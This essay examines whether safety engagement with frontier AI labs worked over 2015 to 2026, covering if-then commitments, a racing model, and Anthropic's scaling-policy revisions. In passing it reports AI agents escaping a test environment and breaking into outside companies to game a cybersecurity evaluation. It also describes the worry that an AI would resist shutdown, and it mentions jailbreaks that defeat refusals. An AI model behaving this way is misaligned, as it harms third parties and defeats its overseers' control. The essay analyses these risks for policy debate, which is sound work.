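# What a decade of working with frontier AI labs on safety has achieved, and whether the record supports calls to halt them

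## Reforming the labs or stopping them: the disagreement and the decade it concerns

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are all frontier labs. Their main products are large neural networks that work with text, images and computer code, and they increasingly sell these as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The amount of computation they use sets them apart from most software companies. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs while a model trains. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model to need more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in its *Summary* (2026) of a treaty it wants governments to sign, cites an estimate that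 about thirty models had passed that mark by 2025.

Since about 2015, people who fear that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe have worked with the labs developing it to try to make it safer. Others who share this fear think the effort is hopeless or, worse, that it improves the labs' reputations. They want governments to halt development before it reaches superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human minds.

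### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

One worry is misuse. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A model might stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, greatly increasing the number of people able to make them. Labs train their models to refuse such requests, but in 2024 users could still get around the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, could remove the refusals altogether.

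The other worry is loss of control. Engineers adjust a model's billions of weights until its outputs score well in training, rather than programming its aims directly. Nobody can yet tell from the weights what the model will pursue in situations its training did not cover. Unintended aims are mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but the makers of a system that plans and hacks better than they do might be unable to correct them, because being switched off would interfere with almost any aim the system had and so give it a reason to resist.

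How likely this is remains a matter of judgement. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers didn't intend) between 10 and 90 per cent if it came soon. A critic who replied to MIRI online put the chance of extinction below 20 per cent, and complained that MIRI relies on analogy and makes few predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. A small example of the underlying problem has since emerged. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. This is a long way from extinction, but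 the agents pursued a target well past the limits their makers had set.

### Reformist engagement and its channels

Reformist engagement is the attempt to make frontier labs safer while they continue to develop AI. For years it was the usual choice for anyone who took the risk seriously. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) calls it the insider approach, which means working with labs, research centres and think tanks to influence safety procedures and government policy.

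Funding is the oldest way to influence the labs. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined its board. Directors can question the chief executive and, in principle, vote against him. Safety staff work closer to the product, where they build tests and training methods and argue their case in meetings. Safety frameworks are the labs' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They are meant to settle a hard decision before a finished model is waiting for release.

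Outside testers do not work for the lab. They include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Promises to governments are more embarrassing for labs to break. By 2024, sixteen companies had announced that they would have safety frameworks by a 2025 summit in France. Open letters, journalism and staff petitions put public pressure on labs, usually over one decision at a time.

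The lab normally has the final say in these arrangements. Managers can overrule a researcher, a company can rewrite its own policy, and testers see only what the lab chooses to show them unless a law requires more. Defenders of engagement know this, but argue that people inside the lab and written commitments still prevent some bad decisions.

### If-then commitments

The most detailed tool of reform is the if-then commitment, a company's promise to delay developing or releasing a model that reaches a stated capability until stated safeguards are in place. For example, if a model can walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company must ensure that consumers cannot easily get that help from it, or else hold the model back.

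Karnofsky calls the capability in such a promise a tripwire. His fuller version pairs the tripwire with two safeguards. The lab may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not even keep such a model, which probably means pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

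Everything then depends on the tests. The ideal experiment would give untrained people basic equipment and a model, tell them to make and release the weapon, and compare their results with those of a group that had no model. That would be too dangerous to run. Most testers therefore set easier tasks, such as questions about biology and chemistry, and reason that a model that does badly on these would give poor advice on the weapon itself. Even this inference can fail, because the model may do better with other prompts, more tools or further training. A good score is also hard to interpret, since the model may have memorised similar questions. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by introducing the safeguards when tests show that the model is fairly close to the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

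Three labs had detailed frameworks of this kind when he wrote, some more binding than others. OpenAI graded risks from "low" to "critical" and said it would release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and develop further only those that scored "high" or below. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and committed to pause if it could not meet the measures a level required. Google DeepMind listed critical capability levels but reserved the right to choose the accompanying safeguards case by case. All three have since revised these policies.

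Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits the idea to METR, Karnofsky, the British government and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Researchers at GovAI, a policy institute that began in Oxford, and the labs' safety teams have also spent years on frameworks and testing.

Karnofsky's argument in *We're Not Ready* is mostly about coalitions. Some people find the risk far-fetched, some expect safety research to keep up with help from better models, and some worry more about America falling behind its rivals. None of these groups would support an immediate halt, but each could agree that certain findings would justify one. He reasons that once they agree on this, the dispute is about which findings, and governments have a rough draft for legislation. He saw a risk that politicians would treat voluntary policies as sufficient, and wrote that regulation would be necessary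 and should almost certainly end up stricter than anything the companies impose on themselves. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Abolitionism and the groups that argue for it

Abolitionism here means the view that frontier development towards superintelligence should stop, because making its developers more careful will not be enough. The campaigners generally use other terms. MIRI writes of shutting development down, PauseAI of pausing it, ControlAI of preventing superintelligence, and Stop AI of a permanent ban. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has come close to claiming the name. Elmore (2025), in *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists*, imagines an 1858 online forum for effective altruists, members of a charitable movement with many followers in AI safety. One of them wants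 to join the campaign against slavery while keeping the plantation job he trained for. The abolitionists in the piece oppose slavery, but the comparison with AI is clear.

MIRI spent many years on the technical problem of giving AI the right aims before it turned to policy. In its 2024 strategy statement, it said it wanted the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent human extinction. It feared that ordinary lawmaking would weaken any serious measure through compromise. Its researchers then drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would halt development until it can go ahead without catastrophic risk. The United States and China would sign first. They would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of what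 GPT-4 took, and move every cluster of chips larger than sixteen Nvidia H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, into monitored sites. States could use force against a violator as a last resort.

Joep Meindertsma founded the protest movement PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) calls for a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. If that proves impossible, the halt would be permanent. PauseAI wants countries to act immediately, but it also asks for a treaty because it doesn't expect any country or company to hold back for long while rivals continue. Today's frontier models far exceed both PauseAI's limit and MIRI's, so either limit would end frontier training as the labs now practise it.

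ControlAI, another non-profit, lobbies legislators. Its central demand, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is a ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence. The plan also includes measures that many reformers would welcome, among them a licensing system and a requirement that companies show, before they run a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Stop AI, the most absolute of the four, wants governments to permanently ban any AI smarter than humans, and it favours civil disobedience. Two former PauseAI members started it in 2024; Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown them out because they wanted to break the law. Both groups reject violence and condemned the attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026.

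"Stop" can therefore mean "never" or "not until it is safe". MIRI firmly favours building superintelligence one day and says that never building it would be tragic. The difference matters little for now, since both demands require the same halt.

The firmer distinction between abolition and reform is what happens by default. A safety framework lets a lab continue development until a test shows danger, and the lab itself decides what the result means. The abolitionist proposals would halt all development until someone has shown that it is safe, to the satisfaction of a government or treaty body. Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compares the abolitionist approach to drug licensing. He points out in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that regulators in effect ban every new medicine until its maker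 has proved it safe.

An OpenAI employee who replied to Tegmark objected that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, or on what separates work towards it from AI development in general. He also expected a prohibition to push the work into secrecy, which he thought would be terrible for safety. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports the senator's call for a pause and a permanent ban. The bill that followed, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, illustrates the problem of definition. It treats as superintelligent any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and a strict court might find that some models already on sale come close to meeting that definition.

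### People who hold both views

Tegmark divides the AI safety community into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race at all. Several readers objected to this division, which leaves out many people. Karnofsky, who defends frameworks, wrote in the same essay that the world would pause now if it were up to him. He hesitated because a pause might be only partial. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or a law might cap large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that several years of progress would arrive at once when the pause ended.

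A commenter on the essay *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* quotes a survey of users of the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of this argument takes place. Thirteen per cent wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI, 26 per cent wanted some form of pause at once, 21 per cent wanted a pause if a particular event occurred or a threshold was reached, and 31 per cent preferred other regulation. Only 5 per cent wanted to speed up AI in a safe American lab. The figures are second-hand and describe one forum, but they suggest that most users' views fall between a permanent ban and acceleration. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, also takes a position in that range. It proposes a conditional treaty whose signatories would halt unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping control.

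The size of the risk does not separate the camps either. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic after writing that technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of destroying humanity's whole future. *The moral critic of the AI industry* reports that Elmore, who also thinks the danger is grave, responded publicly with the single word "Sellout". The two disagree about whether a worried person inside a lab makes it safer or only helps it advance. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, took the second view in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, arguing that safety advocates keep sorting companies into good and bad even though all of them are in the same race.

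By the summer of 2026, some lab employees had come to support a slowdown. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that urged the US government to back an international means of slowing development. It argued that no lab could realistically slow down alone. The signatories asked for less than abolitionists, who want a ban.

### The decade in outline

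- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI.
- March 2017: Open Philanthropy announces its grant to OpenAI.
- 2021: former OpenAI employees found Anthropic.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy.
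- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks.
- October 2025: public figures call for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, as Bloomberg Law reports in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).
- February 2026: Anthropic drops its pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards are missing.
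- June 2026: Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses the break-ins by its agents.
- September 2026: Sanders proposes a pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

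## What each side predicted, and what would count against it

Abolitionists expect labs to absorb reforms, which means formally adopting them, then weakening, reinterpreting or dropping them once keeping them would put the labs at a competitive disadvantage. Reformers expect some reforms to last, or at least to survive until governments turn them into law. People on both sides published their reasons and some fairly specific forecasts in 2023 and 2024, before most of the relevant events.

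### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of the competitive pressure. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

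A disaster is worth 0 to everyone and a success is worth 1 to the winner. To a losing team, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety *s*. The runner-up has two sensible options:

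- It can stand aside and let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, so standing aside is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. To win, it must bring its own safety just below *s* − Δ, giving up enough precaution to make up for the capability it lacks. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also what undercutting is worth.

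The runner-up stands aside as long as undercutting pays no better:

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, since a win is worth *s* to it. If both teams start out careful and gradually cut their precautions, they stop when the leader's safety level reaches its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/*e*, because the runner-up no longer gains by going lower. If Δ/*e* is above 1, the leader can take every precaution, so its safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and briefly explain that winning would not make up for the runner-up's extra risk.

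If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. The leader cannot choose a higher level without being undercut. At enmity 0.5, for example, the runner-up would undercut a safety level of 0.7, because undercutting would be worth about 0.4 to it and standing aside only 0.35.

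As the leader's lead shrinks towards zero, so does its safety, unless the teams are completely indifferent to who wins. Knowing more about rivals can also make disaster more likely. With two teams at enmity 1, and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if no team knows anyone's capability and 67 per cent if they all know everyone's. With five teams the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. This complicates the case for publishing more test results, which reformers generally want, because labs can also use those results to see how close their rivals are.

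The paper's payoffs show why a lab might break a safety pledge, though the paper does not discuss pledges. Suppose the leader, still 0.3 ahead at enmity 1, pledges a safety level of 0.9. The runner-up can now win with safety just under 0.6, so the chance of disaster falls from 70 per cent to about 40. But the leader loses a race it would have won and ends up with nothing. Even if its managers made the pledge sincerely, the leader will want to drop it as soon as it thinks the runner-up is about to overtake.

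The model simplifies a lot by assuming that there is one race with one winner, that every precaution slows development, and that everyone agrees on how large the risk is. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, a commenter objected that developers have their own reasons to be safe in some respects, because their systems have to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, so we can't use the model to predict how much safety to expect from either, but it suggests that trouble is more likely when rivals are close behind.

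### Co-optation

The racing model includes teams but no reformers. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied what happens to outsiders who join an organisation, using the case of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South. He used "co-optation" to mean bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to protect it from a threat.

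In what Selznick called formal co-optation, outsiders get seats, titles and a share of the public responsibility, but no real power. In informal co-optation, the organisation gives real influence to people strong enough to harm it, usually without saying so. The TVA did both. It emphasised ordinary farmers' participation in voluntary associations, while the agricultural colleges and the established farm lobby gained a large say in its farm programme. The agency ended up defending the interests of the colleges and the lobby against other parts of the New Deal.

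Abolitionists mostly have the formal kind in mind when they criticise engagement. A well-known safety researcher on an advisory committee makes a lab look responsible whether or not its managers take the advice. But the farm lobby changed the TVA's policy because the agency needed its support. Safety researchers also have things labs need, such as scarce technical skills and credibility with governments. The record can show whether they have used these to win any power over decisions.

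### Why reformers expected better

Reformers dispute the assumption that safety always slows a lab down. Anthropic has described a "race to the top", in which one lab adopts a safety practice, customers, recruits and officials come to expect it, and rivals copy it so they don't look worse. In the model's terms, some precautions would add to a team's score.

This is plausible for safety that customers can see. A company that sells an agent loses business if the agent deletes its clients' files. It is less plausible for protection against a rare catastrophe, since a lab that skimps on this may look like one that doesn't until something goes wrong. Scaling policies, safety frameworks built on if-then commitments, are partly an attempt to fix this. Under the kind of policy that METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes, the people who want to release the next model have a reason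 to want the safeguards finished.

Reformists also hope that voluntary practice will become law. Adding a legal minimum to the racing model shows why this would help. Suppose both teams must keep their safety at 0.6 or above, with the same lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1. The runner-up can't legally cut its safety enough to overtake a leader at 0.9, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.9 and still win. A voluntary policy doesn't protect the leader in this way, because the runner-up can ignore it.

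### What the reformers forecast

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal on 26 September 2023. It thought it was realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise these policies, and the labs would work out the details by following them. Eventually several labs would have policies tested in practice, and regulators could draw on both the methods and the people who had used them.

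METR also wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". It wrote that paragraph in an edit a month later, after readers worried that it seemed to be offering the policies as a substitute for regulation. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, a forum post that preserves an earlier wording, called the policies a "pragmatic middle ground" and claimed that adopting one should be a strong and reliable signal that a developer "will in fact" notice when scaling has become too dangerous, and react. After the edit, adoption should "ideally" be a signal of how likely the developer was to do so, which is a more careful claim and also much harder to prove wrong.

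METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the thinking behind these policies. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) estimated that a very good policy, carried out effectively, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. He expected stronger signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, and thought realistic requirements would then lead developers either to manage the risk or to pause. He thought even early policies like Anthropic's would help by creating urgency and making a pause more likely. He admitted that a tenfold reduction might leave a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and that people could reasonably refuse to call this responsible.

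He worried mainly about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out. He believed that the policies made effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought they made it harder. A commenter on the essay thought this prediction had already failed, arguing that lobbying governments to adopt the labs' own framework would let the labs continue scaling without being held to account.

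One supporter of the policies was less confident. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, they agreed with most of Christiano's essay and guessed at a fivefold reduction in risk. They also called Anthropic's policy an IOU on the most important questions, and listed whether labs would follow through as an open question.

Karnofsky's forecasts were mainly about politics. In his 2023 essay, he expected that if the public strongly supported regulation, governments would require at least what companies had already accepted. Without that support, he thought industry standards that included conditional pauses would still be a major benefit.

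None of these people forecast that a lab would stop regardless of what its rivals did. METR suggested that a policy could let a developer keep scaling if it thought other developers' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using this exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's 2024 primer for Carnegie gave a shorter version, in which a lab could stop following its commitments if someone who wasn't following them came close to building more capable models.

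### What the critics forecast

In a widely read *Time* essay in March 2023, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. Because he was predicting what the technology would do, labs could keep every promise they have made without proving him wrong, unless those promises stopped them from building such a system or made it safe.

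Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour were more concerned with the reformers. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they accused people in AI safety of protecting their influence by hiding their real view, that in a saner world all progress towards human-level AI would already have stopped. They said that scaling policies were being used to "safety-wash" the race, and that people racing to build AI cited these policies to argue against a moratorium. They also predicted that if safety researchers, funders and lab leaders publicly said what they believed and coordinated on it, this would gain far more time than any scaling policy. This forecast is hard to check because nobody has tried that approach.

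The replies to their post contain sharper predictions. One commenter predicted that without objective tests that everyone had agreed to, a lab "may well not stop", since it could always argue that pausing alone would not help. Another, who defended the reformers, put the overall chance of doom at 35 per cent. This commenter estimated that it would fall to 25 per cent with a pause on scaling by executive order in 2024, to 5 per cent with a good regulatory agency enforcing something like scaling policies, and to 3 per cent with an international pause of ten years or more that included hardware. The commenter said the numbers were not well considered, but almost all of the expected benefit came from a strong regulator, and the list did not include companies acting alone.

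The most detailed critic was Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted as simeon_c (2023), he predicted that labs, given their track record, would not adopt ambitious policies without government intervention. He expected them to push for a weak version of the framework as regulation, and to argue that pausing was unrealistic and would harm innovation or help foreign rivals. He thought policymakers would probably accept the weak version because it differed from a strong one in details that nobody had quantified.

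He also attacked METR's exception, which he called the "white knight clause". It lets a good company race ahead to protect the world from bad ones, but he argued that every company thinks it is the good one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would say they had to be at the frontier to solve alignment, and Meta would say it was preventing a concentration of power. He thought having to justify the decision to the authorities would not deter a company much if those authorities were so inattentive that it felt it had to step in.

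Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied the next day as evhub. He agreed that existing policies were insufficient but said the real disagreement was over whether passing them into law early would make stricter laws easier to pass later. Hubinger thought it would, and he expected AI's growing economic importance to bring many chances to legislate in quick succession. Campos thought there was too little time to revise a weak law before the risks became serious.

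### The danger of a theory that fits everything

A critic can dismiss a lab's new safeguard as window-dressing, then call it absorption if the lab later removes the safeguard. Neither outcome supports a theory that fits both. Some critics come close to arguing this way. A later essay, *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, complains that most people online still hesitate to treat the labs' "PR moves" as what they are. That complaint is fair only if there is some way to tell a PR move from a real safety measure.

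Reformers can make the same mistake. They can credit engagement for every promise a lab keeps, and explain each broken one as a lesson learned or say things would have been worse without them. Karnofsky defended Anthropic's revised policy in 2026 partly by saying that he had always seen the original as a first version to improve on. That may be true, but Campos had anticipated the argument in 2023, when he asked for evidence that safety standards in any industry had grown more ambitious within about five years of a modest start. The example he could think of was aviation, where it took decades and a series of crashes.

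Abolitionists have a good reply to the charge that their theory fits everything. They can say that absorption means labs make concessions that burden them little and withdraw those that become burdensome. Both sides would expect a lab to publish a policy or set up a committee, so neither step should count for much. The reply fails only when the critic waits until a lab has made a concession to decide that it was a light burden. To avoid that, people have to estimate how much a promise will burden a lab before the lab has to keep it.

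It also helps to ignore motives, because people will argue indefinitely about whether a lab's managers are sincere. They don't need to settle that to establish that a lab delayed a profitable model, even if it did so to protect its reputation.

But the case for a halt rests on more than absorption. Even if labs kept all their promises, the promises could be too weak, since, as METR conceded, nobody can be sure of building tests that catch the early warning signs. A long list of broken promises, on the other hand, would not show that a worldwide halt was achievable. We can learn a good deal from the record about how labs behave under pressure, but less about what governments should do.

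### Five checks

The table sets out five questions that later evidence can answer, with what each side should expect if it is right.

| Check | If reform works | If labs absorb reforms |
|---|---|---|
| Did labs keep costly promises when they applied? | Labs delay or restrict models at a visible cost, at least in some cases | Labs keep the cheap promises and break or rewrite the costly ones |
| Did labs weaken their texts as thresholds drew near? | Labs tighten some terms and loosen others as they learn | Labs loosen terms shortly before they would take effect |
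| Did retreats follow rivals' moves? | Labs retreat when new evidence shows that a risk is smaller than they thought, or openly use an agreed exception | Labs retreat when a rival catches up or drops a similar promise |
| Did outsiders gain power to block a release? | Access for testers grows into some authority over the decision | Testers get access and publicity, and managers keep the decision |
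| Did voluntary practice become binding? | Governments require what careful labs already do, then ask for more | Labs resist binding rules, or governments pass weak ones that leave the labs in charge |

**Costly promises.** A promise counts as evidence only if its condition has been met. If a lab promised to pause at a certain capability but has never built a model that reached it, the lab has neither kept nor broken its promise. But the lab usually runs the test itself, so a finding that a model falls just short deserves as much scrutiny as an open breach. The promise must also have caused the cost. Labs delay products for many reasons, and a delay caused by a chip shortage doesn't show that a lab kept a safety promise.

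If a lab weakens its safety policy as its models approach a threshold, the timing alone doesn't prove bad faith. Engineers learn most about a threshold as they approach it, so honest revisions will cluster there too. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because if labs were only correcting mistakes, some of the late revisions should make the policy stricter. The original wording also matters, because a lab can retreat from a vague policy without changing the text. Campos pointed out that a word like "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that when something unlikely happens, nobody can tell whether the lab managed the risk badly or had bad luck.

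**Rivals' moves.** The racing model applies most directly to this check, since a shrinking lead should mean less safety. METR's exception complicates it, because a lab that continues in response to a rival might be doing what the reformers proposed. But a lab meets the exception's conditions only if it presses hard for regulation and then publicly announces that its own work is no longer safe. If it just deletes the promise and carries on, the abolitionists' account fits better.

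Outsiders' influence can range from reading a lab's report, to testing the model themselves, to publishing what they find without the lab's permission, to stopping the release. Selznick's term "formal co-optation" covers every arrangement that leaves the decision with the lab. Christiano noted early on that Anthropic could change its policy by publishing the change and getting its board's approval, and that effective independent oversight would be better. Publishing without permission is an intermediate case, because it gives testers no veto but can make a bad decision harm the lab.

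The reformers' case depended more on binding rules than on any other check. Some laws now build on safety frameworks, so the open question is how much these laws add. A law that makes companies publish and follow a policy, but lets them rewrite it whenever they like, is close to what Campos feared. A law that itself sets the required level of safety would be strong evidence for the reformers, particularly if its drafters relied on what labs had already done.

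### How far one observation should move anyone

Most events will fit both accounts to some degree. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an event is if one account is true than if the other is. Multiplying the odds you gave the first account beforehand by this ratio gives your updated odds.

Suppose someone gives even odds to absorption and working reform. A lab then drops a demanding promise just before it would apply. Say the chance of this was 80 per cent if labs absorb reforms and 40 per cent if reform works, since even a fairly successful movement sometimes fails. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2, so the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of absorption, and its probability rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent.

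Now suppose the lab had kept the promise. That had a 20 per cent chance under absorption and a 60 per cent chance under working reform, so the ratio is one third and the probability of absorption falls from 50 to 25 per cent. Anyone who counts a broken promise as evidence for absorption must count a kept one as evidence against it, and with these numbers the kept promise should change their estimate more. A published policy that both sides thought 90 per cent likely has a ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate.

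The percentages are invented, and people will disagree about them. Writing them down in advance is still useful because it shows whether two people disagree about what happened or about what they expected.

It is easy to overcount the evidence when several labs do the same thing. Suppose four labs drop similar promises in one year. Treating these as four independent observations means multiplying by 2 four times, which gives odds of 16 to 1 and a probability of 94 per cent. But the labs might all have been reacting to one event, such as an election that ended any prospect of regulation. If that event was enough to make all four retreat, the first retreat made the other three nearly certain on either hypothesis, so they add almost no evidence and the ratio stays near 2. In real cases, the ratio will usually fall between 2 and 16, depending on how much the labs' reasons overlap.

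If the shared reason was competition, the racing model predicts it, but the four retreats are still closer to one observation than to four. A lab that held on while the others gave way under the same pressure would be more informative than another retreat.

The five checks also overlap. A single revision could break a promise that was hard to keep, weaken a text near its threshold and follow a rival's release, so one decision would appear under three headings.

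## How the labs' safety frameworks changed from 2023 to 2026

Anyone can run two of the five checks by reading the labs' own policies: whether a lab loosened its terms as it neared a threshold, and whether it retreated because of its rivals. Anthropic is the best case to start with. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, was the first safety framework, and eleven other companies later adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund on GovAI's research blog. Anthropic also keeps old versions online. Its policy page lists eight versions up to May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), and a ninth took effect that July.

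### The promises of 2023

In version 1.0, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it explained that it had described these two levels in detail and deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about models at those levels.

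Anthropic promised to pause if a level's safeguards were not ready in time. It also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it should have defined the tests for ASL-4 by the time it had ASL-3 models.

Anthropic would run its full tests whenever a model's effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms, had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to ensure that a model that passed would still be below the danger line with six times the effective compute. Testing after a fourfold increase left a margin for error, since this sixfold buffer could be overestimated by a factor of 1.5 without a model crossing the line between tests.

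The one exception for other developers' conduct, as Williams and Freund quote it, applied in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help defend against it. The exception would not have covered a rival simply having a better product.

### Version 2 and the approach to ASL-3

By October 2024, Anthropic had missed some of its own requirements, which it disclosed on its policy page. Its latest evaluations were three days late. Some of them omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody could predict buffers with confidence. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

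Version 2.0, published that month, relaxed several of the same rules. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the changes. Anthropic now had six months instead of three to retest a model it kept improving after training. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect capabilities. Instead of relying on tests fixed in advance, it required its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from a threshold. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help had been a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards, but now it would only prompt more tests and faster preparation.

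The same revision made the policy stricter in other ways. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, introduced formal reports on capabilities and safeguards, and brought in outside experts to comment on its assessments. From these changes alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that the lab was learning from its first year under the policy.

The exception for rivals is harder to explain that way. Williams and Freund report that in version 2 Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. This is close to the exception METR had suggested in 2023, but it let Anthropic out of its promise even if the competitor was merely careless. The executive summaries of Anthropic's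 *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describe the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct groups, and said it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and split the AI research threshold in two.

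Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the only insiders the standard left out were highly sophisticated ones working under a state's control. The new version left out all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to protect its weights against a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, probably through a jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's refusals). It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, later said he also thought it would have been unrealistic to secure the weights against sophisticated staff with authorised access in the time available.

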